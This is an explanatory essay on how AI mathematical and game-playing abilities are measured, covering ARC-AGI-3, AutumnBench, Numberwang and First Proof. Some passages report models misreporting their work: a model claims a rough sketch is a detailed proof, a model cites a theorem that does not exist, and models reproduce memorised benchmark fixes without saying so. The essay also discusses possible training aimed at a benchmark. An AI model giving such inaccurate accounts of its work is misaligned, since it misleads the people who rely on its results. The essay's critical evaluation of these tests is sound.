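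The bias would matter less if AI systems did equally well on problems of other kinds. In July, Romik expected AI breakthroughs to remain fairly short for at least a year and to consist mostly of counterexamples and rare objects. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which came four months later, establish that no small formula-like circuit can do a certain job. That is a statement about every possible circuit, so AI systems are no longer good only at finding objects. But a collection of constructions is still not a fair sample of mathematics, and a high score on it would still be weak evidence of the ability to, for example, build a new theory.

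### The Fields medallists' objection

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours with thousands of agents (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Three days later, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

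The medallists object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, though they don't deny that AI can solve major problems. In their view, solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution, sometimes until it fitted into a student textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly crediting earlier work. The medallists fear that if solutions appear faster than anyone can absorb them, the field could lose the ideas and students it depends on.

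Part of this is a warning about harm to mathematics, which is a separate question from what the tests show about AI. The remark about landmarks does concern the tests. Solving a famous problem used to be strong evidence of insight, because a person without a new idea would almost certainly have failed. A system that can draw on most of the literature and run thousands of agents for days may succeed without a new idea. Its solution is then weaker evidence of insight, though it still shows that the system can solve the problem.

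According to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), more than 150 professors accused AI companies in June's Leiden Declaration of misleadingly presenting particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning.

The medallists' declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some prominent mathematicians disagreed with it. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, gives his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). He agrees that mathematics is in a crisis, and that people learn a lot from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between powers, which helped him years later when he studied the subject properly. But he thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who want understanding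 and solve problems to get it, to those who want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He feels closer to the second group and doesn't want to tell them that their attitude is wrong.

Gowers's own research offers some support for the medallists' point about evidence. His group at Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models learned to prove interesting theorems without using the group's discoveries.

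Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two more replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He writes that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines with enough computing power, that is a discovery too. It may well be, but the discovery would be about the problems, so Nguyen and the medallists disagree less than they seem to about what a solution proves about the solver.

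M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but thinks the medallists should have examined their own institutions. Universities hire people by their lists of publications, and he thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

An AI proof can lead to understanding if someone works through it. While trying to follow GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Bloom found that he could restate it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which seemed a more natural way to see it. He has written a sketch for other mathematicians. By then, the Lean checker had already accepted the original proof.

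## Unfamiliar games and hidden rules

Open problems run out as people and AI systems solve them, and nobody can produce new ones on demand. Games are easier to supply. A tester can write one after a model has finished training, so the model can't have read a guide to it. The game's program keeps score, so judges have little to dispute. The tester can also compare the AI system with people playing the game for the first time, instead of with an arbitrary pass mark.

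The comparison is fair only if the game is also new to the AI system. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, but it learns each game by playing against itself, typically millions of times. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* points out that this training can't start until the rules are fixed, and that the trained system would fail completely at a different game. If developers retrained AlphaZero for the new game, strong play would show that the training method works, but not that the system learns quickly.

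### Games with the rules given at the start

In general game playing, a research field that Michael Genesereth of Stanford University did much to shape, a program receives the rules of a game only when the match begins. The rules are written in a formal language and specify the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the value of each outcome. The program then chooses its moves without human help. In competitions it runs on an ordinary laptop and plays against other programs, so the results don't show how it compares with people.

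A program that can read a game's formal rules can also simulate the game. Before each move, it can play out thousands of possible continuations and pick the move that most often leads to a win. The same method works for many different games, so a win may be evidence of little more than good search.

Scientific American proposes a version for language models called the Gardner test, after Martin Gardner, who wrote for the magazine about mathematical games. The tester reveals the rules in English when the game begins, and a system that breaks any of them fails. This strictness is useful because a language model may revert to the usual rules of a game it knows. However, the proposed games are a weakness because a language model has probably read about all of them. Connect Four, Hex and Pentago are standard in general game playing, and Gardner's variants of noughts and crosses have been in print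 for decades.

In a test from Epoch AI, a model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, and only the last two games count. It can use the first eight to explore, and can keep notes. Since anyone can buy the game, a good score reflects both what the model learned in those eight games and what it already knew. Comparing its first game with its last would help to separate the two.

### ARC-AGI-3

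In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal of each game. The games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, but they assume players know about objects, simple geometry and gravity.

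In one of the games, cd82, one key turns a container and another pours paint, and the aim is to copy a picture shown in the corner. The ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 runs by two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Opus had learned what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never worked out from this that it should line up the container before pouring the paint.

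The score for each level depends on how many moves the system makes compared with people:

level score = (human moves ÷ system's moves)²

If people need 10 moves and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and the testers stop a run at about that point to save money. Using fewer moves than people earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that finishes all but the last level of a five-level game can't score more than 67%.

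The formula doesn't count how much thinking goes into each move. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that measuring efficiency by moves alone is an opinionated choice. A person who thought for an hour about every move would also do well on this measure, but few people would think for that long.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that everyone can.

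The number of human moves in the formula also comes only from people who finished the level. At launch it was the second-best result of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April 2026 the foundation had switched to roughly the middle result among those who finished, which is easier to match.

No leading model reached 1% under either version of the scoring that spring. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto called the result both scandalously bad and scandalously good in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The score was nearly 20 times that of the previous model, GPT-5.5, but it was low given that OpenAI's models were already refuting Erdős conjectures and most people can manage these games with a little patience.

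The scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first model to translate the games into algebraic notation. The latest results are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The table separates scores in the standard setup from scores where the model kept its hidden reasoning between moves.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved | Source |
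|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | | Alberto |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | | Faisal |

Blind search does not explain the highest scores well, because it would take too many moves. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer moves than people on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position. In the standard setup, the highest reasoning setting scored 62.7%, compared with 38.6% for the medium setting. It also cost less, at about $26,000 compared with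 about $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves.

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will contain tasks that require new ideas.

### AutumnBench

A player can win a game while misunderstanding much of how it works. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates exploring a game from being tested on it. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds, including simulations of growing plants and versions of old strategy games. Most have a 16-by-16 grid. A model receives the grid as a table of colour names, while people see it on a screen.

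In the first phase there is no score and no goal. The player can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, for as long as it likes. When it says it is ready, it gets one of three tasks:

- **Prediction.** The player watches a recording with part of the grid hidden, and picks which of six pictures shows what is behind the mask at the end.
- **Change detection.** One rule of the world changes partway through, and the player has to say when. A late answer gets partial credit and an early one gets nothing.
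- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The first five models tested on AutumnBench scored between 15.7% and 27.5%, while people came close to the maximum. A later table adds Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall. It did best at planning (55.8%) and worst at change detection (19.8%). The same model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so the models of late 2026 would probably do much better on AutumnBench too.

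The human score overstates how well a typical participant did. Twenty of the 517 participants attempted each task, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile result because many participants seemed to make little effort. On a pass-or-fail task, people therefore get full marks if about five of the 20 pass. If all 20 guessed on a prediction task with six options, at least five would be right about 23% of the time, while a model that guessed once would be right 17% of the time. People are probably better than these models, but the size of the gap depends partly on the use of the 80th percentile.

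The records of how people and models explored may be more informative than the scores. People reset every world at least once and then tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which Warrier and colleagues interpret as experimenting by changing one thing at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. Models stuck to the rules they had inferred even when they noticed that the test contradicted those rules. Warrier and colleagues caution that they haven't shown resetting caused the better scores.

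### Hidden rules for lists of numbers

You can test the same skills without a grid. In the *Numberwang* pilot, from December 2024, 11 language models each tried to discover ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. The idea came from the psychologist Peter Wason, who published a similar experiment on people in 1960. For each rule, *Numberwang* used this procedure:

1. The model sees three lists that follow the rule.
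2. It proposes hypotheses and writes five new lists to test them.
3. It learns which of its lists follow the rule, and revises its hypotheses.
4. It can repeat this for up to 19 rounds before it gives a final answer.
5. Another language model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, judges whether the answer is equivalent to the real rule.

One set of examples was 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18, then 7, 7, 14, 21, and then 4, 4, 8. The rule is that each number after the first either repeats the one before it or is the sum of the previous two. From these examples, you might guess instead that every number is a multiple of the first and that the numbers never go down. Testing 5, 5, 10, 15 wouldn't expose the mistake, because that list fits both your guess and the real rule, but testing 5, 10 would, because it fits your guess and breaks the rule.

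The models often failed to look for tests like this, despite repeated instructions in the prompt to try to disprove their hypotheses. Some responded to contrary evidence by adding special cases to a wrong rule instead of dropping it. Four models found none of the ten rules and five found one each. OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, and the average across all the models was 11%.

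These results are weak evidence about any one model. With only ten rules, a score of four is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The best-scoring model was also the judge, and each model got only one conversation per rule. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with the smaller models, the model failed to answer in the required format, which is a separate skill from finding rules. The models may also have seen some of the rules in training. One rule, a variant of a well-known number sequence, was easier than expected, possibly for this reason.

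The human comparison is weak too. Only about 20% of Wason's participants found his rule, that the numbers must increase, but he had deliberately given them a misleading example. The people who ran the pilot played four rounds with each other, using different rules, and solved each in 2 to 11 turns.

They planned a larger study with randomly generated objects that no model could have read about. A made-up "zorple" might have a numerical property that doubles whenever you perform a certain operation on it. The model would choose its own experiments, and the testers would check whether it could, for example, predict the results of new ones.

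### How new a game has to be

Suppose a tester invents a game with five coloured tiles in a row and a target row above them. One key moves the leftmost tile to the right end, and another swaps the two leftmost tiles. The player has to work out what each key does and that the goal is to match the target row.

If the tester replaces the colours with pictures of fruit, the game is still the same, because the same solution works. Chess with renamed pieces is still chess, and a system that recognises it can use everything it has read about chess. Other disguises are much harder to recognise. In one game, two players take turns picking different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses, since you can arrange the nine numbers in a square whose rows, columns and diagonals are exactly the winning sets.

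The designers of ARC-AGI-3 check for such duplicates by asking whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. The fruit version of the tile game would fail this check because one program could solve both it and the original.

A new game can also reward exhaustive search as much as understanding. Five tiles have only 120 possible arrangements. A program with no information about what the keys do can try each key in each arrangement, record the results, and reach the target within a few hundred presses. A player who understands the keys can sort the tiles in at most 36 presses. If the test records only whether the player succeeds, both get full marks. Under the ARC-AGI-3 formula, a search that took 240 presses would score about 2% if the human result were 36 presses.

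Adding tiles separates the two players even more clearly. With 12 tiles there are about 479 million arrangements, far too many to map by pressing keys, but the same sorting method takes at most 253 presses. The game would be worse if the tester chose at random where each key leads from each of the 120 arrangements. It would be completely new, but there would be nothing to understand. The player with the best map would win, and an AI system could easily beat people just by having a better memory.

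This problem affected the preview version of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that did no learning but explored systematically, keeping a map of the screens it had seen. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on leading language models. For the full version, the designers generally required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they exempted opening levels, which serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

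Even the tile game isn't completely new to a system that has read about sorting, and people also rely on what they know about objects and space. Warrier and colleagues adopt three criteria for novel games from earlier work by Ying and colleagues: the games should have new structures, be intuitive to people, and be varied as a set. The first two are in tension, because people can't find a game intuitive if it resembles nothing they know.

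Familiar features can also mislead a player. In the foundation's study of 160 runs, models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Sokoban. In ls20, GPT-5.5 wasted its moves on the theory that the game might be Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

### Objections and the designers' replies

Companies may train their models on games similar to those in a test. Claude Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have targeted the skills that the benchmark tests. The ARC Prize Foundation credits the model's high score to better reasoning. Guanghan Ning partly tested both explanations with Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 described the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before its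 first move, so it must have recognised them. It scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. The test is only one private benchmark, but it suggests that part of the gain was narrow. The foundation defends against such training mainly by keeping 110 of its 135 games private and making them different from the 25 public ones. It also aims to leave specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

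Another objection is that a model may understand a game but misread the screen, since models can be very bad at visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting faces or connected regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%.

The designers reply that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without extra software and 97.1% with a scaffold from Duke University, so it must have been able to read the screen. This isn't quite conclusive, because the scaffold let the model write code to extract information from its record of earlier screens, and that code may have done some of the reading. The later scores are better evidence, at least for the newest models, because a system that misread the screen could hardly finish almost every game in fewer moves than people.

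The Duke scaffold also illustrates the worry about software written for particular games. Its developers had worked with three of the public games, and Opus 4.6 still scored 0% with it on another game, BP35. A scaffold can even contain the solution. The foundation released one that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation therefore keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard and lists them, unverified, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

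OpenAI made the opposite complaint, that the official setup was too restrictive. The setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of cd82, the paint game, when the company preserved the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard. This makes it less likely that a lack of understanding caused every failure in the game.

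With these settings, the model scored 38.3% overall. That is almost five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI said the score had tripled, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He admits that this makes it harder to compare companies. By September, the foundation was publishing a score for each setup.

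## Telling reasoning from recall

A tester can write a game that no model has seen, but a mathematical problem is nearly always related to published ones, and a language model may have read most of them. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the solution already existed and how much the model added than to ask whether the model reasoned or remembered.

### A scale from recall to new concepts

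A model that gives a correct answer may have done any of these things, in rising order of how much it added:

1. It repeated an answer from its training data.
2. It found the answer in an obscure paper and recognised what it was.
3. It adapted a method that had solved a similar problem.
4. It joined the problem to a method that nobody had tried on it.
5. It formed a new concept that makes the problem easier to understand.

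OpenAI caught models repeating answers when it audited SWE-bench Verified, where they reproduced some of the original human fixes.

AI has found existing solutions to some of the Erdős problems. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem #339, which looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Google's Gemini found a better-hidden solution, to problem #1089, in an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper that no one had noticed solved it.

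Gemini had to recognize that the remark amounted to an answer, which takes some understanding. But somebody had already done the mathematics, so the find is almost no evidence that Gemini could have solved the problem. By February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, but mostly through searches like these, so AI itself had solved far fewer.

It is hard to be sure that a solution isn't already in print. In January 2026 Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, solved problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously with no prior literature found "as of the date of this writing". An earlier solution could still turn up, since the remark about #1089 had gone unnoticed for more than 40 years. The Lean proof was also hard to read, so mathematicians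 couldn't judge how new its ideas were until it was translated for the write-up.

In the first section's example of adapting, three systems solved a problem by translating a published proof into a new setting. The best-known case of joining is probably GPT-5.4 Pro's solution of another Erdős problem, #1196.

New concepts are the hardest to recognise. Novelty alone isn't enough, because a short script could print thousands of new definitions, and a few might be useful. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a human example. Before Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Hamilton had to invent a process that explains how they change. There seems to be no agreed example of an AI result at this end of the scale.

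### A familiar formula that nobody had tried

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro problem #1196, which had been open for 60 years. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he used a single prompt and didn't know the problem's history.

The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. The primes are one example, and 4, 6 and 9 are another. Erdős gave each set a score by adding 1/(n log n) for every number n in it, where log is the natural logarithm. In 2022 Jared Duker Lichtman proved that no primitive set scores higher than the primes, which score about 1.64. Problem #1196 concerns primitive sets that contain only large numbers. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the highest possible score for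 these sets approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed gets larger.

GPT-5.4 Pro used the von Mangoldt function, Λ, a standard tool for studying primes. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ(q) for all the divisors q of a number n gives log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12, and the other divisors contribute 0.

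Lichtman, Terence Tao and others later developed this into a method based on random walks. One such walk starts at a very large number and moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12, it goes to 6, 4 or 3 with probabilities of 28%, 44% and 28%. With a suitable start, it visits each large number n with a probability of about 1/(n log n), the amount n adds to the score. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk can land in a primitive set at most once. The probabilities for all the numbers in the set therefore add up to at most 1, so the score can't be much higher than 1.

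Tao told Scientific American that people who had worked on the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than they expected. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked out of habit, though he reportedly called it clever rather than original. He also said the model's raw proof was poor and needed an expert to work out what it meant.

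These judgements are largely consistent. The formula was old and came from a neighbouring part of mathematics, so the model connected two fairly close ideas. But specialists had failed to make that connection for decades, so the model could not have produced the result just by repeating or finding an existing solution.

### Questions from after the training cutoff

The simplest guard against recall is to ask a question whose answer appeared only after the model's training cutoff. A benchmark called RealMath automates this by collecting questions from papers posted after the cutoffs of the models it tests. A correct answer still doesn't prove that the model reasoned its way there. The model may have learned the method from decades-old work, the new paper may repeat an earlier result by accident, and a model with a search tool can look the answer up. The questions also need replacing when developers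 train newer models, because the training data may include the answers.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tried a more informative version in August 2025, which he describes in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). He chose a paper that was too recent to be in GPT-5's training data and had a second version with an improved main result. He asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the result in the first version and used the second as an answer key.

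The paper is about gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill:

next point = current point − step size × slope

L is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. The paper is about which step sizes guarantee that the function's value never drops more in one step than in the step before. The first version proved this for step sizes up to 1/L and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved it for step sizes up to 1.75/L.

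After less than 18 minutes, GPT-5 Pro proved it up to 1.5/L, which closed two-thirds of the gap. Its proof combines standard inequalities to show that each drop exceeds the next by at least

(1.5/L − step size) × (change in slope)²

This can't be negative if the step size is at most 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof, and checked the model's reasoning to make sure it hadn't searched the web. He thinks most experts would have needed a few days to get this far, and some only a few hours.

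On the scale, GPT-5 Pro's proof counts as adapting a method. Bubeck calls it a more canonical variant of the proof in the paper's first version. The human authors instead reached 1.75/L with a clever weighting of different inequalities. This difference is further evidence that the model hadn't seen the second version. The trial covers only one paper, but Bubeck says it was the first he tried, so he didn't select a success from among many failures.

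The model did get one hint from the first version, that the answer lay between 1/L and 1.75/L. Bubeck adds that internal OpenAI models, which could think for hours, later found the full 1.75/L without seeing the paper. To interpret that result, you would need to know the models' training cutoff, since the paper had been online since March.

Another trial in the same report shows that a model can get a large hint even when it can't recall the answer. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently worked them out in a paper the model couldn't access. The model wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca then gave it the much simpler equation for empty space, which it solved, and when he repeated the original question it found all the symmetries. The model hadn't copied the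 answer, but it had help from the simpler problem, which Lupsasca chose knowing the answer.

### Altered tasks and deleted subjects

A tester can also alter a known task so that the known result no longer applies. Richard Schwartz of Brown University did this with his own theorem about paper Möbius bands, the loops you get by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. He had proved that the strip must be more than √3, or about 1.73, times as long as it is wide. In the altered problem, the band consists of triangles, and each must change shape so that its edge along the band's border gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The answer is still √3, but the theorem about paper doesn't apply.

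Schwartz wrote in advance that a system would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate it. He also said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. One of the four systems applied his theorem as if nothing had changed, and the referees rejected its solution. The other three translated his proof. The alteration therefore exposed the system that was repeating his result, but it couldn't prevent the others from adapting his proof, as Schwartz had expected.

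Alterations can also reveal recall when a model changes the problem back. Lauren Williams of Harvard asked for a random process whose long-run probabilities are given by a certain family of polynomials. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the models often replaced her polynomials with a simpler family for which she and two co-authors had already solved the problem. But if a tester disguises a problem so heavily that it becomes much harder to read, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to recall.

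A more radical proposal is to remove a whole subject from the training data. In an online discussion about what would be impressive in a language model, one participant suggested removing every mention of angular momentum, the quantity of rotation in a moving system, but keeping mentions of momentum and rotation. A tester would then give the trained model some examples and time to think before asking it about angular momentum. The participant contrasted this with a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave", which is easy for a model to learn because the category only combines two familiar ideas.

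The obvious drawback is the cost of training a large model for one experiment. Deleting a subject completely is also very hard. A filter that searched for "conservation of angular momentum" would miss Kepler's second law, which expresses the same principle by saying that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It would also miss descriptions of skaters who spin faster as they pull in their arms. If the tester removes all of these, the model loses so much physics that a failure would be hard to interpret.

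Another participant proposed training a model only on numbers and addition, explaining multiplication to it in terms of addition, and seeing how much it could work out from there. This would separate reasoning from recall much more cleanly, but the model would be very unlike the ones people argue about.

### First Proof

A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by using a problem they have just solved but not published. The answer must also be hard to guess, as a five-page proof would be. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, showed GPT-5 Pro data from his laboratory, and it correctly predicted that briefly treating certain immune cells with a sugar-like compound would make them better at killing cancer cells. He had confirmed this but not published it. GPT-5 Pro also gave a plausible mechanism, but the cells could only get better, get worse or stay the same, so one correct prediction is weak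 evidence.

First Proof, the largest project of this kind, began with Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026), that many well-publicised demonstrations of AI in mathematics "did not really reflect my experience as a mathematician". He and ten colleagues, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, contributed ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. None of the eleven worked for or advised an AI company during the project.

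They published the questions with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and released the answers on 13 February. Beforehand, they had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models and dropped any for which a model revealed an existing answer. They had turned off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Some answers still drew on recall. Hairer had forgotten that a rough sketch of his proof was on his website, and ChatGPT quoted it, wrongly claiming that it was a detailed proof. In the organisers' own tests, the public models answered only two of the ten questions correctly, and closely related work had already been published on both. One question, from Joe Kileel, was a variant of a theorem he had published in 2024, though the model's proof differed from his. The other came from Tammy Kolda, who thought the model's solution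 was better than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in a 2016 paper. The model hadn't cited the paper, and she could find it only because she knew what to look for.

The companies did better with internal systems. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) reports that OpenAI got five right and Google six. Nobody formally graded these answers, and it was unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the company's attempt a one-week "side-sprint" and admitted that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

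Abouzaid thought the correct AI solutions had the flavour of 19th-century mathematics, because they assembled existing tools instead of inventing concepts. But mathematicians outside the organising team who reviewed one proof called it beautiful and said they would never have thought of its approach.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. The contributors had tested the problems only through services that kept no data, and dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from the literature. They couldn't test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in advance because no such service offered it.

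Thirty specialist referees met at Harvard to grade the solutions, which the editors had labelled with animal names to hide which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Fixing a mathematical gap counted as a minor revision only if the referee was so sure an expert could do it that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct solution couldn't fail for bad writing or missing citations. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

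The third round, in October, tested five systems on problems whose known solutions ran to as many as 12 pages, up from eight. The table gives the June results and the three October scores that First Proof (2026) announced.

| Round | System | Problems solved (of 10) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil, a scaffold built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA's Moonshot, built on GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
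| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 |
| June | Princeton's Momus, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil, built mainly on GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

ProofCouncil's June score might easily have been seven, because OpenAI server errors kept it from answering one problem that both other systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro solved. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven". Technical faults also corrupted part of Momus's run. In October, at least one system solved each of the ten problems. The problems were new, so the scores don't measure improvement exactly, but the systems had clearly become much better at this kind of work in four months.

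### What the referees learned about recall

One of the June problems shows that a model can fail because it recalls too little. Suppose some weights add up to 1, and you include each one independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the included ones total at least p with probability at least p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had made progress by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an old and only partly solved problem about sums of numbers. They considered this connection their main new idea.

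No AI system connected the problem to the conjecture. ProofCouncil came close. Its central tool was a special case of the conjecture in a different form, and it used this to prove the inequality for a family of values that seems to be new. The referees passed its solution. If it had recognised the conjecture, it could have looked up a published theorem and obtained a better result, covering every value of p up to 10^−46.

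Models can also recall results that don't exist. For a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, then deduced the result from it. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the paper doesn't contain it. A grader who checked only the logic might have passed the solution.

Missing citations make it harder to tell how much of a correct solution was recalled. Two systems solved a June problem in computability theory with arguments very similar to those in published work by Dan Turetsky, but neither mentioned him. The referees thought it reasonably likely that the systems had drawn on his work, but couldn't be sure. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) therefore had the October referees score attribution separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten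 solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

First Proof can't produce many questions. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician creates and answers only a few suitable ones a year. Its page limits also exclude the long arguments in which people most often develop new concepts. The organisers plan another round for January 2027.

### If all reasoning recombines what is known

Some people argue that the distinction between reasoning and recall is a mistake, because every proof starts from existing definitions and theorems, and mathematicians learn their methods from other people. If a model that recombines known ideas is only recalling them, then so is every mathematician. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto came close to the first part of this argument when he said that nothing in mathematics is without precedent. He also said that originality is often harder to judge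 than correctness, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών;*.

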